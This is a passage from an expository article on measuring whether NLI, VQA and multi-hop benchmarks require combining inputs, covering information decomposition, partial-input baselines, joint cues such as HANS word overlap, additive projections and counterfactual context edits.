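The last two rows of the table follow from the first three, so there are only three measurements for four unknowns. Choosing a value for R determines the rest:

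U_Q = I(Y; Q) − R

U_E = I(Y; E) − R

S = I(Y; E, Q) − I(Y; Q) − I(Y; E) + R

If no part can be negative, R can't exceed the smaller of the two single-input amounts, and it must be large enough to keep S from going below zero. Any value within these limits fits the measurements equally well. The measurements fix the difference R − S, so any increase in R, the shared information, requires an equal increase in S, the joint information. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, point out that older measures reported only this difference, which is zero whenever R and S are equal, however large they are.

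Extreme results narrow the possible values of R, U_E, U_Q and S. If the evidence alone carries no information, R and U_E must be zero, and the three measurements then determine U_Q and S. If removing the evidence loses no information, U_E and S must be zero.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Let the label Y consist of two fair bits, a and b, so that there are four equally likely labels and guessing scores 25%.

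In world 1, the evidence is a and the query is b. Each input gives half of the label, so a model given only one input must guess the other half.

World 2 adds a third random bit, c. The evidence is (a, c) and the query is (a, c XOR b), where XOR gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Both inputs contain a. Each input's second bit looks random by itself, but together they give b, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For example, if a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, both inputs read (1, 1). The first bit gives a = 1, and the matching second bits give b = 0.

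| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the evidence only | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with the query only | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with both | 100% | 100% |
| Shared information R | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Unique information U_E and U_Q | 1 bit each | 0 bits each |
| Joint information S | 0 bits | 1 bit |

No combination of these three scores can distinguish the worlds, even with unlimited data and a perfect predictor. But the worlds are very different tests of understanding. In world 1, a model can process each input separately and put the two results side by side, while in world 2 it has to compare the inputs to find b.

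A repair would also have different effects in the two worlds. If someone deletes a from the query in world 2, accuracy with both inputs stays at 100%, because the evidence still contains a. If someone deletes b from the query in world 1, that accuracy falls to 50%.

### Rival definitions of shared information

Most people would expect the values in the table, but not every definition gives them. Griffith, Chong and colleagues discuss both worlds as standard examples in *Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness* (2013). Under Williams and Beer's original measure, world 1 has one shared bit and one joint bit, the same as world 2.

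For each label value, the original measure takes the smaller of the two amounts of information that the inputs provide, then averages these minimums. In world 1, each input always provides one bit, so the measure counts one shared bit, even though one input gives a and the other gives b. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) explains that reducing the same uncertainty is a stricter condition than reducing uncertainty by the same amount. Under the alternative measure in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), world 1 has no shared information and world 2 still has one shared bit.

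One can also argue that world 1 contains shared information. Rename the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 as A, B, C and D. If the answer is A, the evidence rules out C and D, and the query rules out B and D. Both inputs rule out D, which is a kind of overlap. Liardi and colleagues describe this disagreement as one of the main divisions in the field, where they count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus.

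One of the most influential definitions comes from Bertschinger and colleagues in *Quantifying unique information* (2013). It keeps the statistics that link the evidence to the label and the query to the label, but allows any pairing of evidence with queries that is consistent with both. The joint information is the amount by which the real pairing beats the least informative one:

S = I(Y; E, Q) − min I_D(Y; E, Q)

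where the minimum is over all distributions D with the same two sets of statistics. In world 1, each input gives its half of the label under any pairing, so S is 0. In world 2, some pairings make the second bits useless, which lowers the information from two bits to one, so S is 1. Tian and Shamai (2025), in *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain*, give this quantity a practical meaning. If two receivers each get a different signal from one transmitter, S is a lower bound on how much more they could receive by pooling their signals.

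Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* that this definition lets a researcher calculate R, U_E and U_Q without any items that contain both inputs. But the researcher needs to know how often each piece of evidence and each query occurs with each label, which two accuracy scores don't provide. They estimate 4.92 for joint information and 0.79 for shared in VQA 2.0, the data set with paired images that Goyal and colleagues built. For judging sentiment from videos of people talking, where words and facial expressions often agree, they estimate 0.04 for joint and 0.26 for shared. They first had to sort images and texts into a limited number of clusters, so the exact figures depend on that step.

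A better definition of R may not settle the matter. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three requirements, each modelled on a property of ordinary information theory, can't all hold, including the requirement that no part is negative. The identities for the two removal tests are unaffected, because every definition of R has to satisfy them. But a claim about how much joint information a benchmark has depends on which definition is used, unless one of the extreme results applies.

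### Describing a model instead of the data

All these quantities describe a data set and what an ideal predictor could learn from it, not how much a particular model relies on an input. The same formulas can describe a model if Y is the model's own answer, correct or not.

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) separated the unique, shared and joint information that 26 open models used on four multiple-choice benchmarks. To see how a model answered from the image or the text alone, they replaced its internal representation of the other input with random noise of a similar scale. Shared information and information unique to the image were small throughout, so the models differed mainly in joint information and information unique to the text.

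They also removed the images and measured the loss of accuracy. Models with more joint information tended to lose more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on two benchmarks but only 0.46 and 0.40 on the other two. The identities predict some relationship of this kind, because removing the image loses U_E + S and U_E was small. The match is looser partly because accuracy is measured against the correct labels, while S describes the model's answers, right or wrong.

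### Information that a model can use

Mutual information also assumes unlimited ability to decode an input. If someone encrypted every sentence in SNLI, the mutual information with the labels would stay the same, but a language model would find the task much harder. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, therefore measure information relative to a family of models V, such as all the models that fine-tuning BERT could produce:

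I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any model f in the family can achieve, where f[X](Y) is the probability that f gives the correct label after seeing X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an empty input. In practice, researchers fine-tune one model on the real inputs and another on empty strings, then compare the two on held-out items. If the model with empty inputs gives the correct label a probability of 1/3 and the model with real inputs gives it 0.9, that item contributes 1.43 bits. If the model with real inputs gives it only 0.1, the item contributes −1.74 bits.

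The choice of family can change the result completely. In world 2, a linear classifier can't compute XOR because it only adds up a separate contribution from each bit. It would score 50% with either input or with both, so this family can't use the joint bit, although a small neural network could.

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the following amounts for BERT on SNLI. The last column is the simple average of the three classes.

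| Input | Entailment (bits) | Neutral (bits) | Contradiction (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.19 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.00 |
| Only words that occur in both | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.30 |

The premise alone gives no information about the label, since each premise appears with all three labels. This is one of the extreme results that determine all four parts. If we apply the same accounting to usable information, R and U_E are zero, U_Q is 0.57 bits and S is 0.62 bits. About half of the information BERT can use is therefore in the hypothesis alone, and the other half needs both sentences.

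Joint information isn't necessarily evidence of reasoning, though. If an artificial data set's labels depended only on a combination of code words in the two inputs, all the information about those labels would be joint. In SNLI, shuffling the words reduces the information BERT uses by only 0.07 bits, so most of that information doesn't depend on word order.

The drop from removing an input also has a version for usable information. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, use it to test whether an input adds anything to a feature that the model already has. With the query as that feature, the formula is

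I_V(E → Y | Q) = H_V(Y | Q) − H_V(Y | Q, E)

For BERT on SNLI, this is 1.19 − 0.57 = 0.62 bits. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.969 bits for the full input with T5-base. They average over the tokens of a written answer, so their figure isn't directly comparable with BERT's 1.19. The words that occur in both sentences supplied 0.289 of those 0.969 bits, a share similar to the one they supplied for BERT.

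### Both removals on one benchmark

Few recent benchmarks report both tests, but PoVisLE does. It has 2,366 questions about 1,117 images and tests knowledge of Polish language and culture. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran six model configurations with the full input, without the question and without the image. Each cell below gives the three accuracies in that order, in per cent.

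| Model | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 65.9 / 56.0 / 29.1 | 83.9 / 51.5 / 54.2 | 64.5 / 0 / 12.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B, with reasoning | 64.1 / 51.8 / 24.1 | 80.5 / 52.0 / 54.1 | 55.7 / 0 / 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 / 47.7 / 24.0 | 78.7 / 51.0 / 52.2 | 56.6 / 0 / 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 / 53.0 / 4.4 | 80.5 / 45.4 / 48.3 | 54.9 / 0 / 1.0 |
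| Gemma-4-31B, without reasoning | 56.5 / 39.5 / 11.8 | 76.9 / 53.1 / 50.7 | 42.5 / 0 / 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without reasoning | 45.3 / 40.0 / 19.0 | 77.6 / 51.7 / 50.0 | 51.9 / 0 / 9.8 |
| Random guessing | 0.4 | 50 | 0 |

The difference between removing the question and removing the image depends a lot on the answer format. On multiple choice, Claude loses 8 points without the question and 57 without the image. The order reverses for open answers, where every model scores zero without the question and most get a few right without the image. On yes/no questions, both removals leave the models close to chance.

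Removing the question leaves the multiple-choice options in the prompt. If a photograph shows a castle and the options are four castles, a model can choose the one in the picture without seeing the question. With open answers, the model receives only the image and would have to guess both the question and the exact Polish wording of the answer. It will almost certainly score zero, and that score doesn't measure how much the image suggests about the answer.

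The scoring rule also affects the two removals differently. For a question with k options, Kołos and colleagues present the options in k rotated orders, and the model must choose correctly every time. A model that guesses independently in each order succeeds with probability (1/k)^k, which is 0.4% for four options. A model that picks one option by its content and keeps it in every order succeeds with probability 1/k, or 25% for four options. PoVisLE has 4.29 options per question on average, so such a model would score roughly 23 or 24%.

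GPT-5.4's score of 24.0% without the image is 60 times the official chance level but no better than always choosing the same arbitrary option. The scores without the question, from 39.5% to 56.0%, are clearly above both baselines. Reasoning raised these scores by 12 points for Gemma and 16 for Qwen. Part of that gain may come from choosing the same option more consistently, which raises the score.

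Claude's 4.4% is far below what a consistent guesser would get. Refusals may be one reason, because a single reply that asks for the missing image makes the whole item wrong. If Claude declined at random half the time, it would answer all four versions of only one item in 16. Kołos and colleagues counted refusals only for open questions with the full input, so we can't check how often Claude declined here. It scored 48.3% on yes/no questions without the image, so it probably answered most of those. It may have refused more often on multiple choice, or its guesses may have followed the position of the options.

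Quality control during the benchmark's construction was also stricter for the test without the image than for the test without the question. Annotators rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the image. For the test without the question, they reviewed only multiple-choice items that models answered correctly more than about 60% of the time. These checks lowered scores without the image but left room for fairly high scores without the question.

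The yes/no questions come closest to a clean comparison because they have no informative options and are scored in a single pass. The models score 77–84% with both inputs and 45–54% with either one alone. If the labels are balanced and neither input alone carries usable information, then R, U_E and U_Q are all zero and all the information the models use is joint. However, as with the prompted models on SEA-NLI, a trained classifier might find cues that these models missed.

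For multiple choice, a fourth condition with only the options would help explain Claude's 53.0% without the question. Kołos and colleagues mention that Claude could be matching the options to the image or spotting implausible options. If Claude still scored close to 53.0% with only the options, it would be getting most of those answers from the options themselves. If its score fell sharply, it would be relying mostly on the image.

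## Patterns visible only when both inputs are present

On PoVisLE's yes/no questions, models did little better than guessing when either the image or the question was removed. This suggests that neither input alone is enough to predict the answer. It doesn't show that the questions require reasoning, because the answer may still follow from a simple *joint cue*, a pattern that predicts the answer only when a model sees both inputs but isn't the reasoning the task is meant to test.

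### Labels hidden in the data

Feng and colleagues built two artificial versions of SNLI to demonstrate the problem. For the first, they made three copies of each item, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction".

A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance on this data because every hypothesis appears with all three labels. A classifier with both inputs scores 100% by copying the premise. The hypothesis-only test doesn't reveal this flaw, but a premise-only test does, because the premise alone is also enough to score 100%.

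The second version defeats both tests. It adds one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair of code words determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

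Every row and every column contains all three labels, so knowing one code word doesn't help predict the label. In the most extreme case, the data set contains only these nine pairs. Both partial-input baselines then stay at chance, while a model that memorises the nine pairs scores 100% without understanding any language.

Benchmark makers who filter items with partial-input baselines could miss such patterns. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice data set whose makers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model, then solved it easily with the full input. BERT may have found cues that depend on both inputs, or it may simply have been better at the task, and we can't tell which from the filter.

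### One noun from the premise

Feng and colleagues also looked for joint cues in the real SNLI by training BERT on the hypothesis plus only the last noun of the premise.

| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.10 |
| Hypothesis and the premise's last noun | 74.6 |
| Full premise and hypothesis | 88.28 |

The noun added 4.5 points, about a quarter of the gap between the hypothesis-only and full-input models. Feng and colleagues describe this as solving 15% of the "hard" items, those their hypothesis-only model got wrong (4.5 out of 29.9 points). That appears to be a net figure, so if adding the noun also made the model miss some items it had previously got right, the model must have solved more than 15% of the hard ones.

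One of these items has the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model chose entailment, but with the added word "camera", the model correctly chose contradiction. The most similar training items, judged by BERT's internal representations, included other premises about children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses about crying. The model seems to have learned that "camera" and "crying" together usually mean contradiction.

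One can object that the noun is part of the evidence, so using it is legitimate. People do tend to smile at cameras. In another item solved using the noun, adding "train" makes the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys more likely. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that large models also rely heavily on nouns. When the nouns were deleted from MultiNLI, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 kept only 56%, 49% and 36% of their above-chance performance.

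Feng and colleagues call the noun an artifact because it appears useless to a human reader. That claim is too strong for "train" but right for "camera". The task is to decide whether the premise rules out the hypothesis, and a camera doesn't rule out crying. A model that relies on this pair of words would also predict contradiction if the premise described a boy crying at the camera.

The 4.5-point gain therefore probably comes from both weak but legitimate evidence and joint cues, and the experiment can't separate them. The noun also sometimes reappears in the hypothesis, and this simpler pattern may explain some of the gain.

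### Word overlap

Word overlap between two sentences can be detected only when both are present. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models use this overlap as a shortcut, predicting that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

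Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could handle them with one extra rule about negation and still ignore word order.

They then built a test set called HANS from sentence templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but the premise entails it in half of the pairs. They tested a BERT model that had scored 84% on MultiNLI, the dataset it was trained on.

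| Type of overlap | Example where the rule fails | BERT's accuracy when entailment is correct (%) | BERT's accuracy when it is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| An unbroken part of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| A complete clause or phrase of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

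Guessing would score 50% in every cell. BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, even though its average over the six cells, about 55%, is close to what guessing would score. Three linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored 76%, but their errors were split evenly between the two answers, so they were probably not using the overlap rule.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like sentence pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS to 100%. However, the model could learn a new shortcut from the added pairs. When McCoy and colleagues left out the passive premises that entail their hypotheses but kept those that don't, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It had probably learned to reject any hypothesis paired with a passive premise.

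Models trained on MultiNLI in the ordinary way still tend to predict entailment when two sentences share words. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models chose entailment for 94.7% of HANS pairs. Only half of those pairs are entailment, so the models can't have got more than about 55% right. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on HANS pairs in which the sentences share words but the first doesn't entail the second. It also compares several ways of finding cues so that training can counteract them. When the search covered only single words in one sentence at a time, accuracy on those pairs after training was about 40%. When it included patterns across both sentences, accuracy was 54%, although results varied widely between training runs.

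BERT dates from 2018, so its scores are a poor guide to current large models. Some evidence suggests that overlap also affects newer models. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), large language models mostly did better on the original sentence pairs than on paraphrases with less overlap. The pairs with less overlap also tended to have longer sentences, which may account for part of the difference.

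### Gains without comparison

A model can also gain from having both inputs without comparing them. Suppose a fact-checking data set has equal numbers of true and false claims. Negated claims are usually false, while claims with vague nouns and claims that come with a long passage are usually true. Each of these three cues predicts the correct verdict 70% of the time, independently of the others.

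The passage alone gives 70% accuracy. The claim alone contains two cues but also gives 70%. Both cues are right in 49% of cases, and exactly one is right in 42%. When the cues disagree, the model has to guess and gets half of those cases right, so its accuracy is 49% + 21% = 70%.

With all three cues, the model can take a majority vote. It is right if at least two cues are right:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

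The model scores 8.4 points higher with the full input than with either part alone. To get this gain, it only needs to count the cues in the two parts as votes, without checking the claim against the passage. The amount of joint information doesn't show whether the model makes that check either. Under the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues, all the information that the passage adds here, about 0.09 bits, counts as joint because the claim's own cues are at least as informative as the passage's.

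### Projecting a model onto a sum

A test for this kind of gain comes from Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*. They call a model *additive* if its score for a label is the sum of one score from each input:

f(e, q) = f_E(e) + f_Q(q)

The majority vote is additive, since each input contributes its own votes. For any other trained model, Hessel and Lee calculate the closest additive approximation on a set of N test items. They run the model on every combination of evidence and query, including pairs that don't belong together, and average the scores:

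f̂(e_i, q_i) = mean over j of f(e_i, q_j) + mean over j of f(e_j, q_i) − mean over all pairs

The first term is the model's score for this evidence with an average query, and the second is its score for this query with average evidence. Both include the model's overall average, so the last term subtracts it once. One equation in the paper adds this average by mistake, but the algorithm and the worked example subtract it.

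The worked example has three texts and three images. The real pairs are on the diagonal, and a positive score means "yes".

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | **−1.3** | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | **3.0** | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | **0.7** | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the first pair, the approximation is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8. The other two come to 2.1 and 0.5. All three scores have moved closer to zero, but none has changed sign, so the answers are the same.

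For the code words, by contrast, the approximation's accuracy falls to chance. If a model gives the correct label a score of 1 and the others 0, each label averages 1/3 in every row, in every column and overall. The approximation is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for every label in every cell.

Hessel and Lee applied the method to an artificial task that requires both inputs, to two sets of questions about images that their makers had balanced against shortcuts, and to seven tasks with posts from social media. These are some of the results:

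| Task | Measure | Constant answer | Full model | Additive approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task, neural network | Accuracy (%) | 50 | 99.0 | 53.8 |
| VQA 2.0 | Accuracy (%) | 23.4 | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| GQA | Accuracy (%) | 18.1 | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Whether a tweet's text and image add to each other | Weighted F1 | 17.2 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets | Accuracy (%) | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
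| Intent of Instagram posts | AUC | 50 | 91.3 | 91.1 |

On six of the seven social media tasks, the additive approximation did about as well as the full model. On the sentiment task, the best model beat a simple additive model by 4.8 points but beat its own additive approximation by only 0.2. Nearly all of the 4.8-point gain therefore came from better processing of the text and the image separately, though researchers would normally credit it to better use of the two together.

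These results apply to particular models, and a better model might have found useful interactions in the same data. Liang and colleagues found that joint information was the hardest kind for existing models to capture.

Additive scores can also represent some rules that depend on both inputs. For example, a model can determine whether a hypothesis is longer than its premise by subtracting one length from the other, so the projection preserves this comparison. It also preserves the rule that a ticket is valid only if both boxes are ticked, because a model can count the ticks and require two. Hessel and Lee found that, with one yes/no feature in each input, additive models can represent 14 of the 16 possible rules, all except "the two are equal" and "the two are different". When they sampled more than 5 million random rules with three features in each input, they found none that an additive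 model could represent perfectly.

A large drop after the projection is therefore good evidence that a model combines its inputs in a way that addition can't reproduce, but as the code words show, it isn't evidence of reasoning. Hessel and Lee suggest the method for premises and hypotheses too, but the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of items, so 500 items require 250,000 runs.

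A cheaper measure, InterSHAP, needs only four scores per item. As *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) explains, its interaction term is proportional to

f(both) − f(evidence only) − f(query only) + f(neither)

The interaction between the two inputs is zero for an additive model, and InterSHAP reports it as a share of the model's overall behaviour. In *InfMasking* (2026), that share was 0.25% and 3.81% for models trained on two data sets, MUTE and MAMI. A training method designed to encourage interactions raised it to 8.91% and 6.73%. The estimates need a fair amount of data. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found them too noisy to compare methods on sets of 686 and 138 items.

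### Evidence in several pieces

The evidence may consist of several passages that a model is supposed to connect. In a *multi-hop* question, the model needs a fact from one passage in order to use another. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, use a question about which country became independent when the cold war started. A reader should learn from one passage that the cold war started in 1947, then look for a country that became independent that year.

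Suppose a question asks which country became independent when the cold war began. If only one passage mentions a country becoming independent, a model can answer "India" without using the date. If only one mentions the cold war, the model may find that passage too, and correctly list both as its sources without connecting them. Trivedi and colleagues call this *disconnected reasoning*. Removing the whole question or all the passages wouldn't reveal it, because the model needs the question and one passage to find the answer.

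The test runs the model twice, removing a different one of the two supporting passages each time, and keeps the answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is correct, the model could have reached it without having both passages at once. For questions with more than two supporting passages, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups.

The language model XLNet had an F1 score of 71.9 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. The test attributed only 17.5 of those points to connecting the passages. A much simpler neural network got about as many points that way, so XLNet's higher score came mostly from better disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the passages.

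Trivedi and colleagues then made the task harder by adding versions of each question with a supporting passage missing. A model gets credit only if it recognises which versions lack the needed information and answers the complete one correctly. When they trained XLNet to use disconnected reasoning, it scored 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new ones. *FactCG* (2025) adapts the idea to fact-checking by deleting one sentence from each set of sentences enough to support a claim.

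A model that learned in training when the cold war started can make the right connection without the passage, but the test will still count its reasoning as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and it matters more for today's large models.

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on three multi-hop benchmarks. For each question a model answered correctly, they deleted one necessary piece of evidence at a time. On average, a deletion led to a wrong answer in only 27.4% of cases on MuSiQue, 16.6% on HotpotQA and 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Deleting the same amount of irrelevant text had almost no effect on accuracy.

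They then rebuilt MuSiQue's questions in two main steps. First, they rewrote the evidence with invented names, so that models couldn't recall the answers, and split some facts into several parts. Then they added competing chains of facts. If the correct chain runs from a man's son to a manuscript to a museum, a competing chain might run from his nephew to another manuscript in another museum. On 73 questions that they checked by hand, the results were:

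| Version | Deletions that led to a wrong answer (%) | Accuracy with all the evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 23.3 | 94.9 |
| Rewritten evidence with invented names | 57.9 | 93.0 |
| Competing chains added | 91.3 | 82.8 |

The first step suggests that stored knowledge explains many of the correct answers models still gave to the original questions after deletions. But with invented names, models still answered correctly after 42% of deletions, probably because the remaining text indicated the answer, for example by mentioning only one museum. This shortcut mostly stopped working when the text mentioned two museums.

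A correct answer after a fact is deleted doesn't prove that the model ignored that fact when it was available. A careful reader missing one link might also name the only museum in the text. Tao and colleagues say that their measure doesn't show whether a model used a particular step internally.

Some tests ask models directly whether a set of passages is complete. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which the test maker breaks a chain by changing a name in one passage. A language model that rated each passage separately, with no access to the chain, ranked the original above the broken version in 99.7% of 2,214 HotpotQA pairs because the edited passages were less natural.

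To cancel this cue, Han and colleagues edited both passages, using two substitute names, Y and Z:

| | Later passage is about Y | Later passage is about Z |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier passage mentions Y | Chain intact | Chain broken |
| Earlier passage mentions Z | Chain broken | Chain intact |

Each edited passage appears once in an intact chain and once in a broken one, so any method that scores the passages separately and adds the scores will prefer the intact chains exactly half the time, counting ties as half. The 11 systems that Han and colleagues tested preferred them in 81 to 98% of comparisons, so they must have combined information from the two passages. But a program that only checks whether the name in the earlier passage matches the title of the later one gets 100%. Han and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that the systems respond to matching names, and don't claim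 it demonstrates multi-hop reasoning.

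## What a data set allows and what a trained model does

A program that only matches names can get every ChainCheck comparison right, but that doesn't tell us how the 11 systems got theirs right. The literature on label cues often runs three claims together:

- The data contain a cue.
- A model could score well by using the cue.
- This particular model uses it.

A hypothesis-only classifier that beats the most-frequent-label baseline supports the first two claims but not the third, because the classifier is a different model from one trained on pairs.

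How much a model uses a cue can change even when the cue stays the same. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) trained a model to predict audio from video. The video contained both the event that determined the sound and an irrelevant feature that happened to predict it. The experiment varied only how easy the event was to read. Error on ordinary test items was about 0.001 throughout. Error on counterfactual items, which break the link between the feature and the sound, was 0.263 when the event was hard to read and 0.003 when it was easy.

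Benchmarks also differ in how much full-input models ignore the evidence when models given no evidence score well. Elazar and colleagues tested full-input models by swapping in evidence from other items and counting how many answers changed. On MultiNLI, hypothesis-only models scored 56–62%, and full-input models changed 47–82% of their answers. On SQuAD2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, question-only models scored 94–98.5%, yet full-input models changed at least 98% of their answers.

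In the SQuAD2.0 baseline, however, the input included an unrelated passage with the correct answer inserted, so a model could find the answer by picking out the phrase that didn't belong. The model that scored 98.5% on this input scored only 89.6% on the normal task.

### Changing the context under a fixed hypothesis

Srikanth and Rudinger begin by imagining a person who learns a task from examples that contain cues. That person has to use the cues if the context is removed, but may still learn to do the task properly from the full examples.

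To see what a trained model does, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, once with hypotheses alone and once with full premise-hypothesis pairs. The hypothesis-only model, which their table mislabels as context-only, scored 70%, and the full-input model scored 91%. On the SNLI part of a defeasible inference data set, a model given only the update scored 65%, and one given the full input scored 82%.

These scores limit how much the hypothesis cues can explain. On at least 21% of all SNLI test items, the full-input model must have been right where the hypothesis-only model was wrong. The premise probably helped with most of those items, even if only through a joint cue. For the items that both models got right, the scores don't show what the full-input model used.

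Srikanth and Rudinger next compared how confident the two models were in each item's correct label. The full-input model was generally more confident, which they take as a hint that it uses the context. This comparison adds little evidence beyond the accuracy scores, since a model that is right more often will usually give the correct label a higher probability.

Their main experiment tests the full-input model directly. They chose items that either the partial-input model or a simple classifier based on words and short phrases had labelled correctly, because those were the most likely to contain cues. One author then rewrote the context so that the correct label changed, but left the target unchanged. For example, one hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. The edited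 premise has her sitting on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment.

They edited 300 SNLI items, 50 for each change of label, and 300 defeasible items. A second author labelled the results without seeing the intended labels. Agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for the defeasible items, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that ignores the context would repeat its earlier answer, so it would get the edited item wrong if it had got the original right.

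| Original label | New label | Full-input RoBERTa's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |
| Weakener | Strengthener | 76 |
| Strengthener | Weakener | 75 |

The paper summarises these results as consistently above 70%. That fits the SNLI average of 73%, but not the change from neutral to entailment, where RoBERTa got only 21 of 50 items right. According to an appendix, this change was the hardest, and the model often still predicted "neutral". The figures are also the best of five training runs, so a typical run probably did somewhat worse.

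Cues for "neutral" may have outweighed the new premise, which would explain the 42%. But RoBERTa switched from neutral to contradiction 78% of the time, so those cues didn't generally stop it from changing its answer. Entailment may also be harder to recognise in these items, because the premise has to support every detail of the hypothesis, and neutral hypotheses often contain extra details such as motives.

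The simple word-based classifier scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24.3% on the defeasible ones, which suggests that the edits didn't introduce obvious new giveaway words. But the scores are below chance partly because Srikanth and Rudinger had picked some of the items for that classifier's success on the originals.

### Could use it, or did use it?

The edited items show that RoBERTa can use the context. They don't show that the context produced its answers to the original items.

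Suppose RoBERTa follows the cue in the hypothesis unless the premise strongly supports another label. If the ox hypothesis contains a cue for contradiction, RoBERTa would correctly answer "contradiction" for the green field premise and "entailment" for the Sahara premise. But it would also answer "contradiction" with an uninformative premise, so the green field contributed nothing to its original answer.

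If a different premise would have changed the model's answer, then the original answer did depend on the premise, and the model doesn't ignore premises altogether. But this only shows that a premise can override the cue, which may not happen when the evidence is subtle. A model that changes its answer when the premise mentions the Sahara may still fail when the premise only implies that the girl is in a desert.

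Srikanth and Rudinger's conclusion is more careful than their title, which says that models "don't" ignore context. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" and say that the full-input models overcame the cues in many but not all cases.

Balepur and Rudinger ran a similar test on 12 large language models. They searched six commonsense data sets for pairs of questions whose correct answers could serve as each other's wrong options. In one pair, both questions have the options "the sun" and "the rain", but the correct answers differ. A model that uses only the options would get half of these items right. The models' ranking by accuracy barely changed between the original questions and the new set, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 and 0.91 for two prompt lengths.

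This is good evidence that no model's rank came from being unusually good at exploiting the options. It's weaker evidence about any single answer, because if all 12 models relied on the options to a similar degree, they could all lose accuracy on the new set and keep the same order.

### When the cue and the evidence agree

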